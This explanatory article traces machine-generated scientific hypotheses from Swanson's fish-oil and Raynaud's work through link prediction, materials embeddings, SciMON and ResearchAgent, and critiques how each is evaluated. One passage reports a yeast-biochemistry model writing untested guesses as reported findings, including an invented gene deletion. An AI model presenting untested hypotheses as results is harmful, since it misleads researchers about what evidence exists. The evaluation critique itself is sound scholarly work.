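# AI systems that generate scientific hypotheses, and how those hypotheses are checked

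## What a machine-generated hypothesis is, and the first systems, 1986 to 2022

A machine-generated hypothesis is a testable statement that a computer program proposes to explain an observation or predict one. Such programs predate the current wave of artificial intelligence. DENDRAL, a Stanford project of the 1960s and 1970s, inferred the structures of molecules from chemical measurements, and in the 1980s BACON searched for equations that fit columns of numbers, as King recounts in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026).

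Both programs started from data. Another line of work starts from published papers, because papers taken together can imply something that none of them states. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, began this work in 1986 with a hypothesis about fish oil and a circulatory disorder. Since 2023, researchers have used language models, the programs behind chatbots, to generate hypotheses written out in full sentences. Whatever the method, checking the hypotheses has turned out to be much of the work.

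### Novel, correct and useful

In an invented example, the people of a small town sleep forty minutes less in June than in December, and a program used to explain this returns three hypotheses. The first is that long evenings of daylight delay the release of melatonin, the hormone that brings on sleep. The second is that June pollen wakes people up. The third is that the town's street sweeper, which starts its summer round at five in the morning, wakes the residents of one street.

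The daylight hypothesis is right, but sleep researchers have known it for decades. Nobody has published the pollen hypothesis, but suppose the town gives air filters to half its households and they sleep no longer than the other half. The hypothesis would then be new but false. The sweeper hypothesis is also new, and suppose it is true. It explains only about one of the forty minutes, and hardly anyone who lives off that street would do anything differently because of it.

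A hypothesis is novel if nobody has put it forward before, correct if the world behaves as it states, and useful if knowing it changes what people study or do. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) instead uses two headings, novelty and value, and puts correctness, feasibility and usefulness under value. Correctness and usefulness are worth separating because the evidence for them comes from different sources, often years apart.

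A search can check whether a hypothesis is new, but the result depends on what the search covers. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) concede in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* that nobody can know whether someone has already thought of a connection without publishing it, and they asked only whether the printed record contained it. Searching the printed record is also prone to error, partly because one thing can have several names. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, built a program that had to recognise 223,540 phrases as names for 112,805 distinct things. A search that treats "IL-6" and "Interleukin-6" as different molecules can report an old link as a new one. A program that counts shared abstracts can make the opposite error, recording a connection as known because two terms appear in the same abstract, even if nobody has proposed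 a link between them.

A hypothesis has to be tested to find out whether it is correct. In medicine this means a trial with patients, and two trials of the same hypothesis can give conflicting results. How useful a hypothesis is becomes clear only later, because that depends on what other people do with the finding, and they may do nothing.

### Explanations and research ideas

Much of what is called hypothesis generation produces research ideas instead of hypotheses. A hypothesis, such as "fish oil relieves Raynaud's syndrome", is true or false regardless of what anyone decides to do about it. A research idea is a proposal that combines a problem, a method and perhaps an experiment, such as "teach a language model new facts by enlarging its network in stages". This one may work well, badly or only on small models, but it makes no claim about how some part of nature behaves. Other research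 ideas may contain a hypothesis.

*SCIMON* (Wang, Downey and colleagues, 2023) describes its work as hypothesis generation, but most of its training examples pair a problem in language-processing research with a method for tackling it. Methods and explanations are tested differently. A researcher tests a method by building it and comparing it with existing methods, which in computer science may take only code and computing time. Testing an explanation requires observing the thing it explains.

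Some hypotheses are predictions without explanations. For example, the claim that a certain compound will turn heat into electricity efficiently can be tested even if nobody can explain why it would. Much of the early work produced predictions of this kind.

### Terms the later systems depend on

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to an instruction. An agent is a language model that works in several steps and uses tools, such as a paper search or code that it writes and runs.

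A language model's knowledge is limited to its training text. To get around this limit, retrieval software finds relevant papers or facts and adds them to the model's input alongside the instruction. Shahhosseini and colleagues warn that relying heavily on retrieved text can pull ideas toward topics that already have many papers.

Software commonly uses embedding similarity to pick out relevant papers. An embedding is a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers, that a trained program assigns to a word or a text so that texts close in meaning get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two vectors is usually the cosine of the angle between them, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) that gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. For (3, 4) and (4, −3) it gives 0. The score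 reflects topic and wording better than agreement, so "fish oil helps" and "fish oil does not help" will usually score as similar.

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network in which each node is a thing, such as a drug, a disease or a method, and each link is a relation, such as "lowers" or "is used for". A program can follow these links into a field that shares no vocabulary with the starting point, whereas similarity search returns the texts nearest to a query.

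A language-model judge is a language model instructed to score or compare hypotheses in place of a human reader. A time-split test gives a system only work from before a certain date and scores it on what came after. If the system uses a language model, the model's training text must also come from before that date. Otherwise the answers may already be in the model, a problem researchers call contamination.

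### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Swanson's ABC model starts from specialisation. As a science grows, researchers split into specialties with separate literatures, and the number of possible connections between literatures grows faster than the number of literatures. Papers in one literature can show that A changes some bodily condition B, while papers in another show that B affects disease C. If neither group cites the other, and no third paper cites both, then quite possibly nobody has published the connection between A and C.

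In the 1986 case, C was Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder that restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later search tool, describes how Swanson searched the literature on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients had unusually viscous blood and unusually stiff red blood cells. These reports suggested blood factors as the B term. Swanson then searched the literature on blood factors for titles that did not mention Raynaud's, and found that dietary fish oil lowers blood viscosity and makes red cells more flexible. Fish oil became A, and Swanson hypothesized that it might help people with Raynaud's. This kind of search, from a known C to an unknown A, is called open discovery. In closed discovery, a researcher already suspects a link between A and C and looks for the B terms that connect them.

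Swanson formed the fish-oil hypothesis by going through article titles by hand, according to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*. Software came later, and by 1996 he and Smalheiser had a program named ARROWSMITH. Given two sets of titles from MEDLINE, a database of biomedical papers that then held 8 million records, it listed the words common to both sets, dropped any that appeared on a list of about 5,000 uninformative words, and displayed the matching titles for a person to read. That person had to know the subject, and Swanson and Smalheiser thought the difficulty of interpreting the meaning of titles and abstracts kept much more of the process from being automated.

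Later programs did automate more, by counting co-occurrence, the number of abstracts in which two terms appear together. Small invented numbers show the principle. Suppose that a database holds 1,000 abstracts, of which 20 mention Raynaud's and 25 mention fish oil. None mentions both. Two other terms appear with each of them:

| Linking term (B) | Abstracts with B | With Raynaud's: found / expected by chance | With fish oil: found / expected by chance |
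|---|---|---|---|
| blood viscosity | 40 | 4 / 0.8 | 6 / 1.0 |
| patients | 500 | 12 / 10 | 13 / 12.5 |

The expected numbers assume that terms are spread across abstracts at random, so viscosity and Raynaud's should appear together in 20 × 40 / 1,000 = 0.8 of an abstract. They appear together five times as often as chance predicts, and viscosity and fish oil six times as often. The word "patients" shares far more abstracts with both Raynaud's and fish oil than viscosity does, but barely more than chance predicts, and it links almost any two topics in medicine.

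By chance alone, we would expect only about half an abstract to mention both Raynaud's and fish oil, so finding none is not surprising. The possible connection is worth investigating because both have strong links to blood viscosity. Swanson and Smalheiser wrote that the point was not to "prove" the link between A and C but to draw attention to an association that might merit investigation. The hypothesis could be wrong for several reasons. For instance, fish oil may thin the blood too little to matter, or thick blood may be a by-product of the disease and not a cause.

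DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, randomly assigned 32 patients to take twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and timed how long cold took to stop the blood flow in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks (p = 0.04). Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without an underlying disease, cold no longer brought on an attack in 5 of 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 who took olive oil (p = 0.05). Patients with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another illness, did not benefit.

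Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge*, a letter to an information-science journal, took the trial as support for the method. The support is fair, but the trial was small and the statistics in its subgroups were borderline. It is evidence for the link between fish oil and Raynaud's and much less for the route through viscosity, since the main outcomes were time to onset, finger blood pressure and blood flow. DiGiacomo and colleagues also gave their own reason for running it, that omega-3 fatty acids improve the response of blood vessels to a shortage of blood. The trial can therefore support the hypothesis without showing that Swanson's paper led anyone to it.

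The usefulness of Swanson's hypothesis is more doubtful. Fifteen years later, Wren searched for papers on Raynaud's and fish oil together and found five. Three were about text mining, including Swanson's own. The fourth was the 1989 trial, and the fifth found no significant effect of fish oil on Raynaud's in patients who also had mixed cryoglobulinemia, a blood disorder.

Swanson's next case, from 1988, drew far more follow-up. It listed eleven indirect connections between magnesium deficiency and migraine. One was spreading depression, a wave of suppressed activity that crosses the surface of the brain. Magnesium can inhibit it, and it may play a part in migraine attacks. Another was epilepsy. Researchers had used magnesium-deficient rats as a model of epilepsy, and others had associated epilepsy with migraine. By 1996, Swanson and Smalheiser had counted more than twelve research groups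 that reported either low magnesium in migraine or improvement with supplements.

Two placebo-controlled trials published that same year had different results. *Prophylaxis of migraine with oral magnesium* (1996), a trial with 81 patients, found that attacks in the last weeks of treatment were 41.6% less frequent than before treatment in patients taking 600 mg of magnesium a day, and 15.8% less frequent in those taking placebo. *Magnesium in the prophylaxis of migraine* (1996) used a slightly lower dose and counted patients as responders if the intensity or duration of their attacks fell by at least half. Ten of 35 patients responded on magnesium and 10 of 34 on placebo, and the researchers stopped the trial early. The trials differed in dose, patients and measure of success, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. Judging Swanson's hypothesis correct or incorrect therefore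 requires choosing a specific version of it.

### Too many links

Once programs took over the search, they found very large numbers of connections. Wren processed 12.9 million MEDLINE records, dated 1967 to 2003, and obtained a network of 10.9 million associations. Nearly every term in such a network is closely linked to a very common term, which connects it to most of the others. The problem therefore became ranking indirect links rather than finding them.

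Wren proposed scoring a chain by its weakest part. For each linking term, the score takes the ratio of observed to expected co-occurrence on the A side and on the C side and keeps the smaller ratio, then averages these over all the linking terms. In the invented table, viscosity contributes 5 and "patients" about 1, while a program that merely counts linking terms would count each of them once. To test the score, Wren checked how early the strongest known associations appeared in a ranked list. Over 50 randomly chosen terms, the weakest-link score averaged 43% on this measure, against 9% for counting.

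The result reversed on Swanson's two famous cases, where counting did better than the weakest-link score. Counting ranked fish oil 1,025th for Raynaud's and magnesium 166th for migraine, while the weakest-link score ranked them 1,512th and 458th. Wren did not consider this a failure, and argued that judging a method by whether it repeats Swanson's findings assumes that Swanson's way of searching was the correct one.

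Other researchers still tested their programs by having them repeat Swanson's discoveries. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* describes a program that was limited to MEDLINE records from before 1986 and started from Raynaud's syndrome. Fish oil ranked 141st when the program used all 1,852 linking concepts. It rose to 45th when the researchers changed the ranking rule and kept only the 47 linking concepts that passed both a trained classifier and a filter on the type of concept. *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature* describes a similar test on three of Swanson's cases, again with a date limit of 1986 for fish oil.

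Because of the date limit, these were early time-split tests, but they had very few right answers. Everyone who builds such a system knows the answers beforehand and can adjust the system until fish oil ranks higher. Fish oil's rank also doesn't show how many of the suggestions above it were false. Even the best list put 44 suggestions above fish oil, and nobody has tested them all.

Adam, a robot system that King and colleagues built for yeast genetics and described in 2004 and 2009, tested its hypotheses by experiment instead of ranking them against old discoveries. It represented competing hypotheses in logic, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Adam was limited to a narrow subject whose background knowledge was already formalized. Programs that worked from the literature covered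 a far wider range of subjects but had no laboratory in which to test their hypotheses.

### Link prediction and the time-split test

One way to get more right answers to check a program against is to treat hypothesis generation as link prediction. Researchers give the program a network of concepts as it stood on some date, and it predicts which unconnected pairs are most likely to become connected. They then count how many of those connections appear in the later literature. *Hypotheses generation as supervised link discovery with automated class labeling* frames the task in roughly this way for large networks of biomedical concepts. MOLIERE, a text-mining system from 2017, also tests hypotheses against historical biomedical data, as Kulkarni, Alotaibi and colleagues (2025) note in *Scientific Hypothesis Generation and Validation*.

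The test may have thousands of answers instead of three, and nobody has to pick them by hand. But if a new link only means that two terms appear in the same abstract, the program is credited with a correct prediction whenever researchers study the pair, even when they find no relationship. The cryoglobulinemia study in Wren's search, which found no significant effect of fish oil, would count as a success for the prediction that fish oil helps.

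The best-known time-split test of the period comes from materials science. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) trained Word2vec on about 3.3 million abstracts published between 1922 and 2018. Word2vec is a small neural network that learns to predict which words tend to appear near a given word. Training gives each word a vector, here with 200 entries, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Although no chemical knowledge was built into the program, the five materials with vectors closest to that of lithium cobalt oxide, a standard battery cathode, were all battery cathodes too.

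Chemical formulas and ordinary words have positions in the same space, so Tshitoyan and colleagues could measure how close any material was to the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn a difference in temperature into electricity. Some materials were close to it although no abstract had mentioned them together with thermoelectricity, and the researchers treated these as predictions. The path from material to property resembles Swanson's, but with many B terms at once. One compound of caesium, silver, gallium and selenium scored high because it appeared with words such as "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "optoelectronic", which also appear with known thermoelectrics.

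Two of the three checks compared the predictions with physics calculations and laboratory measurements. Calculations were available for 7,663 of the candidate materials. The ten that the embeddings ranked highest had an average computed power factor, one ingredient of thermoelectric performance, of 40.8 microwatts per centimetre per square kelvin, compared with 11.5 for all candidates and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics. For 83 materials with laboratory measurements, the embedding ranking had a rank correlation of 59% with the measured power factors, compared with 31% for the physics calculations.

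The remaining check was the time-split test. The researchers trained 18 models, each on abstracts up to a different year between 2001 and 2018, and listed the 50 best candidates from each. On average, those candidates were eight times as likely as a randomly chosen unstudied material to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. One of the top five from the model with a 2009 cut-off, a copper gallium telluride, appeared in the literature in 2012 and is among the best thermoelectrics now in use or under study. Suggestions that two more of the five would perform well appeared eight or nine years after the method would first have listed them.

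The factor of eight comes from a weak comparison with random materials. Most materials are poor thermoelectrics, and a chemist would immediately rule out many of them, such as those without a band gap, a range of energies that electrons cannot have. Compared with random materials that have a computed band gap, the factor falls to three. As in link prediction generally, the test also counts a material as a success once it appears in print beside a thermoelectric keyword, however it performed. The test therefore partly measures how well the program forecasts what researchers will study next, and they may well be following the same associations that the program found. The physics calculations and the 83 measured materials are better evidence that the listed materials were good thermoelectrics as well as popular research subjects.

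### What a bare link leaves out

Every system in this line of work returned a pair, such as fish oil and Raynaud's, or a compound and "thermoelectric". In the trial of fish oil, the benefit appeared in primary Raynaud's but not in the secondary form, at a dose of about 6.6 grams of omega-3 fatty acids a day. The pair specifies neither the form of the disease nor the dose.

A program that records only that two terms are linked leaves out whether the effect is good or bad. In another of Swanson and Smalheiser's cases, clinical evidence already suggested that the drug indomethacin might protect against Alzheimer's disease. Their search of indirect connections found a way it might worsen patients' mental functioning.

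The ranking of materials also did not account for practical concerns such as toxicity and price. The 2009 list included compounds of mercury, which is toxic, and of samarium and indium, which are expensive, and nobody had studied these compounds by 2019.

Researchers had recognized for some time that pairs of concepts are a limited way to represent knowledge. Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues (2013), in *A Graph-Based Recovery and Decomposition of Swanson's Hypothesis using Semantic Predications*, called for representations more expressive than the ABC model. Pu, Beck and Verspoor (2025) examined the knowledge graph behind a recent system and concluded that storing knowledge only as pairs makes a program's inferences worse. Wang and colleagues, who work on language models, noted that a pair leaves out the setting, constraints and motivations that scientists consider. Their 2023 system,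 SCIMON, takes a written description of a problem and returns an idea as a sentence.

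## SciMON (2023): ideas rewritten until they differ from earlier papers

Wang, Downey and colleagues (2023) kept Swanson's aim of finding ideas in published papers, but had a language model write each idea as a sentence. Their paper, *Learning to Generate Novel Scientific Directions with Contextualized Literature-based Discovery*, was an early version of the SciMON paper. SciMON also compares each new idea with those in earlier papers and has the model rewrite any that are too similar.

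Most of the ideas concern natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Only a small side study in biochemistry produces claims about nature.

### The task and the data

The input is a few sentences of background and a seed term, a word or phrase that the idea has to involve. In one test case the seed term is "data augmentation", which means making extra training examples by altering existing ones, and the model has to propose a task to use it for. According to the background, data augmentation helps when examples are scarce but causes trouble in tasks where every word has a label, such as marking the names in a text, because altered words may no longer match their labels.

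Wang and colleagues built their examples from 67,408 English abstracts, dated 1952 to 2022, in the ACL Anthology, an archive of NLP papers. They trained on the 58,874 papers from before 2021, tuned on the 5,946 from 2021 and tested on the 2,588 from 2022.

Software divided each abstract into a question and an answer. One program marked the tasks, methods and other technical terms, along with the relations between them, and the researchers kept only the relation "used for". Other programs merged different names for the same thing and spelled out abbreviations. A classifier then sorted the sentences by function, and the background sentences became the input. The sentence with the "used for" relation became the answer, and a term from that relation became the seed. When people checked samples, 91.3% of the extracted terms were right, but only 65.4% of the "used for" relations were, so the researchers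 used a smaller set of cases vetted by annotators for the human studies.

Contamination is probably a minor problem. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, learned mostly from text written before September 2021, and the researchers found no sign that it could reproduce the 2022 test papers. The seed term reveals more about the expected answer, because it comes from the sentence that the system is supposed to match. For example, the seed "speech unit boundaries" shows which part of the problem the original researchers chose to work on. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the task would be harder without the seed.

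### Three sources of inspiration

Before the model writes anything, SciMON retrieves short pieces of text from earlier papers, which the researchers call inspirations. They tried three sources, one at a time:

- **Similar problems.** The software finds up to 20 training cases whose seed and background have embeddings close to the new one, and passes on their answers. For the data augmentation case, these included "low-resource tagging tasks", which is close to what the published paper did, and "visual question answering", which is not.
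- **Knowledge-graph neighbours.** The researchers built a graph of about 197,000 terms and 261,000 relations from the pre-2021 papers. The software takes every term that is one link away from the seed. For data augmentation, one of these was "clinical semantic textual similarity", the task of judging whether two medical texts mean the same.
- **Cited titles.** From the papers that the original paper cites, the software picks up to five titles closest to the input. One of them here was "An Analysis of Simple Data Augmentation for Named Entity Recognition", and named entity recognition, the marking of names in text, is the task that the published paper addressed.

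The cited titles are a big hint, because people who already had the idea chose them. In real use, a researcher would have to supply the reading list before having the idea.

The researchers tried these inspirations with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and T5, a smaller model with public weights. They gave the two GPT models a few solved examples in the prompt and fine-tuned T5 on the pre-2021 cases.

T5 tended to copy. When the background mentioned that hierarchical tables make numerical reasoning hard, its top suggestion was "hierarchical table reasoning for question answering". To discourage this, the researchers added a contrastive term to its training. For each case, the software scores the published sentence and two sentences picked at random from the input, and computes the published sentence's share of the total:

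share = exp(y⁺/τ) / [exp(y⁺/τ) + exp(y₁/τ) + exp(y₂/τ)]

Here y⁺ is the score of the published sentence, y₁ and y₂ are the scores of the input sentences, and τ is a constant that sets how much small differences in score matter. If the scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 and τ is 0.1, the three exponentials are about 2,981, 403 and 148, which gives the published sentence a share of 0.84. If all three scores were equal, the share would be one third. Training pushes the share towards 1, so the model learns to prefer the published idea to repeating its input.

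### The novelty loop

The contrastive term only keeps an idea away from its own background. A separate loop, which needs no training, compares the idea with other papers. It works as follows:

1. The software computes an embedding of the model's idea and retrieves the 20 most similar ideas from the pre-2021 papers.
2. It flags every retrieved idea whose cosine similarity to the new one is above 0.6.
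3. If there are any, it shows them to the model and instructs it to propose something significantly different, while keeping to the same background.
4. It repeats the comparison with the new version, and stops when none of the 20 is above 0.6.

With invented similarities, a run might go like this:

| Version | Highest similarities among the 20 | Above 0.6 | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial idea | 0.74, 0.66, 0.61, 0.58 | 3 | Rewrite, with three earlier ideas shown |
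| First revision | 0.63, 0.59, 0.55, 0.54 | 1 | Rewrite, with one earlier idea shown |
| Second revision | 0.57, 0.56, 0.52, 0.50 | 0 | Stop |

The paper shows an actual run for the seed "speech unit boundaries". The background concerns software that translates speech while the person is still talking. This software has to cut the incoming sound into pieces, and existing approaches often cut through a unit of speech because the units vary in length.

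The model's initial idea was to find speech unit boundaries with a pause prediction model. After one round of rewriting, the idea was a method that used both acoustic and linguistic features to predict boundaries dynamically, with an added claim that it differed from existing research. After the next round, the method was called Adaptive Speech Unit Boundary Detection and combined attention mechanisms, which give more weight to the more relevant parts of the input, with reinforcement learning (training by reward). The published paper proposed a module that moves through the sound in one direction, accumulating acoustic information until it detects a boundary.

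The second revision differs more from earlier papers than a pause predictor does, at least in wording. But attention and reinforcement learning are general techniques that could be attached to almost any problem in the field, and the revision gives no reason why they would help with this one. The published idea is shorter and tied to the difficulty in the background, that the software has to decide before it receives the whole sentence.

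### What the human raters found

Six volunteers with graduate-level training in NLP rated outputs for 50 vetted cases without knowing which model had written each one. They marked each output helpful or unhelpful based on whether it was relevant, clear, scientifically sensible and different enough from the background. They were instructed not to expect breakthroughs.

| Model | Inspirations | Rated helpful |
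|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | none | 73% |
| GPT-4 | knowledge graph | 66% |
| T5 with contrastive training | similar problems | 48% |
| GPT-3.5 | none | 33% |
| GPT-3.5 | knowledge graph | 33% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted with similar solved cases | none | 25% |
| T5 | none | 22% |
| GPT-3.5 | cited titles | 16% |

The choice of model mattered more than the inspirations. Inspirations did not increase the share of ideas rated helpful for either GPT model. T5 did much better with similar problems and contrastive training, but the raters only judged the two together, so their ratings don't show which one helped. GPT-4 also wrote longer sentences, which Wang and colleagues think may explain some of its lead.

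The ratings are noisy. Pairs of raters gave the same label to between 43.8% and 75% of the cases they shared, depending on the pair. Two people who each marked about 40% of sentences helpful at random, roughly the average rate in the table, would agree on about 52%. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is too large for this noise to explain, but the seven-point difference between GPT-4 with and without the knowledge graph probably means little.

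ROUGE-L, an automatic score, measures how much of a sentence's word sequence matches a reference, here the published sentence. T5 with similar problems and contrastive training scored 0.258 and GPT-4 only 0.151, although raters found GPT-4 helpful far more often. T5 had learned the stock phrasing of abstracts from thousands of examples, and GPT-4's longer sentences lost points for their extra words. ROUGE-L also penalises good ideas that differ from the published one.

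Some of the raters also compared GPT-4's two versions. They found more technical detail in the knowledge-graph version in 48% of pairs and judged it less incremental in 45%, with most of the rest tied. They then compared the outputs with the idea in the original paper, and in 85% of comparisons judged the original to have a significantly higher technical level and more novelty. In the other 15%, the original was ambiguous or hard to judge without more of the abstract. The scale offered only "roughly the same level" or "significantly lower", so raters could not place a generated idea above the original. Even so, the 85% result shows that the bar for "helpful" was low, because other raters had called most of the generated ideas helpful.

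To test the novelty loop, five raters compared revised ideas with first drafts on 70 cases. When the inspiration came from similar problems, 88.9% of ideas were substantially different after one round and 55.6% were more novel, so about a third changed without becoming more novel. With the other inspirations, or with none, between 46.7% and 54.4% became more novel. Of the ideas that went through another round, 57.8% became more novel again.

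Raters agreed with each other much more often here, on 87.5% to 93.3% of shared questions. But they knew from the questions which version was the revision, and each round added more than 20 new terms on average, so some of the gain may come from length and from knowing which text was supposed to be better. The raters also compared each idea with its own first draft, so an idea they judged more novel could still be one that the field had already had.

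### The biochemistry study

In a later revision of the paper, the researchers tried the approach outside NLP, on papers about four species of yeast. They trained Meditron-7b, a medical language model, on papers from before February 2023 and tested it on 299 papers published after August 2023, when its pretraining data ended. Two biochemists rated the results.

These results were more favourable. The raters found 35% of outputs helpful when the system had no inspirations, 50% when inspirations came from the knowledge graph, 60% when they came from cited titles and 80% when they came from similar problems. They preferred the generated sentence to the published one in 30% to 50% of cases, depending on the version.

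The study used only two raters, and Wang and colleagues present it as preliminary. The published sentences were also easier to beat than those in the NLP data, where each sentence linked a method to a use and annotators had checked that this link was a main part of the paper's idea. In the yeast data, the published sentence could be any sentence outside the background that mentioned a gene, a chemical or something similar, including one describing a routine step in an experiment.

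One test case used the yeast gene ARO10 as the seed and concerned huangjiu, a Chinese rice wine whose aroma comes largely from the compound b-phenylethanol. Given similar problems as inspiration, the model wrote "Herein, we report that the key barrier" to producing the compound in huangjiu is ARO10. A laboratory could test this hypothesis by altering the gene and measuring the compound. But the model had learned from sentences that report results, so it phrased its guess as a finding. Another version included the claim that two genes "were deleted using the CRISPR-Cas9 genome editing system", although nobody had deleted anything. Readers could mistake these untested proposals for evidence.

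### Distance from earlier sentences

The loop treats an idea as new when its embedding is far enough from those of earlier ideas. But two ideas can share a principle and still be worded very differently. *StructSim* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from the problem of washing clothes with less water. Cleaning with pressurised carbon dioxide and cleaning with near-critical water share a core mechanism, a pressurised fluid, but a similarity score may place them far apart. Conversely, two ideas that use microbubbles may look alike even though in one the bubbles stick to the dirt and float it away, and in the other ultrasound shakes the bubbles to knock the dirt loose.

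Yang and colleagues built a measure that uses a language model to break each idea into purpose, mechanism and implementation, then gives more weight to the core mechanism. Its scores matched the judgements of 12 experts 31% better than the embedding baseline. The ideas were for designs, not research, but the weakness of embeddings also matters for SciMON's loop, which could accept an old idea because it is reworded or send back a new one because its wording is familiar.

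When the loop wrongly flags a good idea as too similar to earlier papers, the model revises it. An easy way to revise a sentence is to add terms, which can make it less similar to every earlier sentence while its core stays the same. This fits what Wang and colleagues found when they read the revisions. The model often added adaptive modelling, graph networks or the fusion of several kinds of input, and sometimes all of them, as in "Dynamic Syntax-Aware Graph Fusion Networks". They concluded that the ideas were often superficial recombinations of popular concepts.

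The loop also compares ideas only with NLP papers from before 2021, so an idea from a 2021 NLP paper, or one long familiar in computer vision, would pass. Distance from earlier work also has no bearing on whether an idea makes sense. *HypER* (2025), the paper on a later system, points out that SciMON does not check that an idea follows from the papers that inspired it. In *HypER*'s data, consecutive papers in sound and unsound chains of reasoning were about equally similar, at roughly 0.98, so similarity could not be used to distinguish them.

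Later novelty checks use embeddings to find candidate matches and another method to judge them. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tested such checks by having a language model disguise 95 published papers as 380 new proposals. Among seven existing checks, those that caught more of the disguised copies also tended to reject more ideas that researchers later published. The team's own check splits a proposal into claims, retrieves the closest earlier claims by embedding, and has a language model judge whether each earlier claim covers the new one. It caught 97% of the copies and rejected 1.5% of the later-published ideas. The same model wrote the disguises and gave the final verdicts, so the check may do worse on copies from another source.

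### The same method with a 2026 model

The human ratings all cover models from 2023 or earlier, including the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so they are poor evidence of what the method can do now.

*ResearchAgent* (2024) reported an originality score of 4.56 out of 5 for SciMON's ideas and 4.77 for its own system's. *AlphaIdeaBench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reran SciMON's retrieval, novelty check and rewriting on Gemini 3.7 Flash, a recent Google model, and compared SciMON with seven other systems that used the same model, on 100 machine-learning tasks. Each system had to return a full proposal, with a hypothesis, experiments and a plan that fitted a fixed budget, and a language-model judge scored the proposal from 1 to 5 on twelve criteria.

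SciMON came second overall, with 4.29 against 4.31 for the winner, CoI-Agent. It had the highest scores for novelty of method (3.95) and of insight (3.78). Under the scoring guide, a solid conference paper gets about 3 for novelty, and a 4 requires a mechanism or formulation that is clearly not obvious. By that standard, SciMON's ideas were better than those of most published papers, whereas raters three years earlier had judged its ideas well below published work. It scored lowest of the eight systems on budget because its proposals included sprawling sets of experiments. It also scored poorly on novelty of setting (1.47), as did every other system.

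The judge was also Gemini 3.7 Flash, so the model was grading its own writing. Zhou and colleagues checked it against reviewers' comments on 600 conference papers. Its scores for novelty of method were within one point of the reviewers' on about 96% of the papers whose reviewers had discussed that novelty. However, the same model had turned the reviewers' comments into scores, and nearly all the papers were a different kind of text from the proposals. Automated judges also tend to rate AI hypotheses as more novel than human ones, according to *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026). Such a bias would raise all eight systems' scores and leave their order mostly unchanged, but it makes the comparison with published papers much less certain.

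## ResearchAgent (2024): ideas revised by simulated reviewers

SciMON sent an idea back for revision only when it resembled an earlier one. A human reviewer would also ask whether the problem matters, whether the method could solve it and whether the experiment is affordable. In *ResearchAgent* (Baek, Jauhar and colleagues, 2024), one copy of a language model drafts an idea, other copies criticise it using questions like these, and the first copy rewrites it.

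The output is also much longer than SciMON's single sentence. It is a full research idea, with a problem, a method and an experiment design.

### From one paper to a proposal

ResearchAgent starts from a single published paper, the core paper. The software collects papers that cite it or that it cites, and keeps those with the most similar abstracts. The language model, GPT-4 in most of the tests, reads the titles and abstracts of the whole group and works in three steps:

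1. It writes a research problem and a reason for studying it.
2. Given the problem and the same papers, it proposes a method.
3. Given the problem, the method and the papers, it designs an experiment to test the method.

One core paper presents labels for the 130,000 neurons in a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, and reports that the strength of the connections varied surprisingly from animal to animal. The problem ResearchAgent proposed was what this variation means for the fly's learning and memory circuits in different environments and genetic backgrounds. Its method was to compare the wiring of individual flies, test how well they learn smells, alter some of their genes with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and model the circuits on a computer. The problem is a topic to study and includes no prediction, such as that flies with stronger connections learn faster.

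### Concepts from outside the group

Papers that cite each other tend to share a specialty. To bring in concepts from other specialties, Baek and colleagues built a store of entities, which are named things such as "CRISPR" or "database". They used a general-purpose program called BLINK to pick out the entities in the titles and abstracts of 50,091 papers, about three per paper. The store records how often each entity occurs and how often each pair occurs in the same paper.

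The software then looks for entities that the core group does not mention but that tend to appear with the ones it does. If the group mentions the entities k₁, k₂ and so on, the score of a candidate e is

score(e) = P(e) × P(k₁ | e) × P(k₂ | e) × …

P(e) is the share of all papers that mention e, and P(k₁ | e) is the share of the papers mentioning e that also mention k₁. The formula comes from Bayes' rule, with the simplifying assumption that the known entities occur independently. The software passes the highest-scoring entities (about 30 in the published examples) to the model.

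The invented database of 1,000 abstracts from Swanson's case can show how this works. Suppose that the core group mentions Raynaud's and blood viscosity, and that there are three candidates:

| Candidate | Abstracts | With Raynaud's | With blood viscosity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smoking | 50 | 6 | 5 | 0.05 × 0.12 × 0.10 = 0.00060 |
| patients | 500 | 12 | 20 | 0.50 × 0.024 × 0.04 = 0.00048 |
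| fish oil | 25 | 0 | 6 | 0.025 × 0 × 0.24 = 0 |

Smoking scores higher than "patients", despite appearing in a tenth as many abstracts, because a larger share of its abstracts concern the topic. Fish oil scores zero because no abstract mentions it together with Raynaud's, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. A real core group has many entities, so nearly every candidate would score zero this way, and the software presumably treats unseen pairs as rare instead of impossible. Even then, the formula lowers the score of candidates that have never appeared with the topic, which are the ones Swanson looked for.

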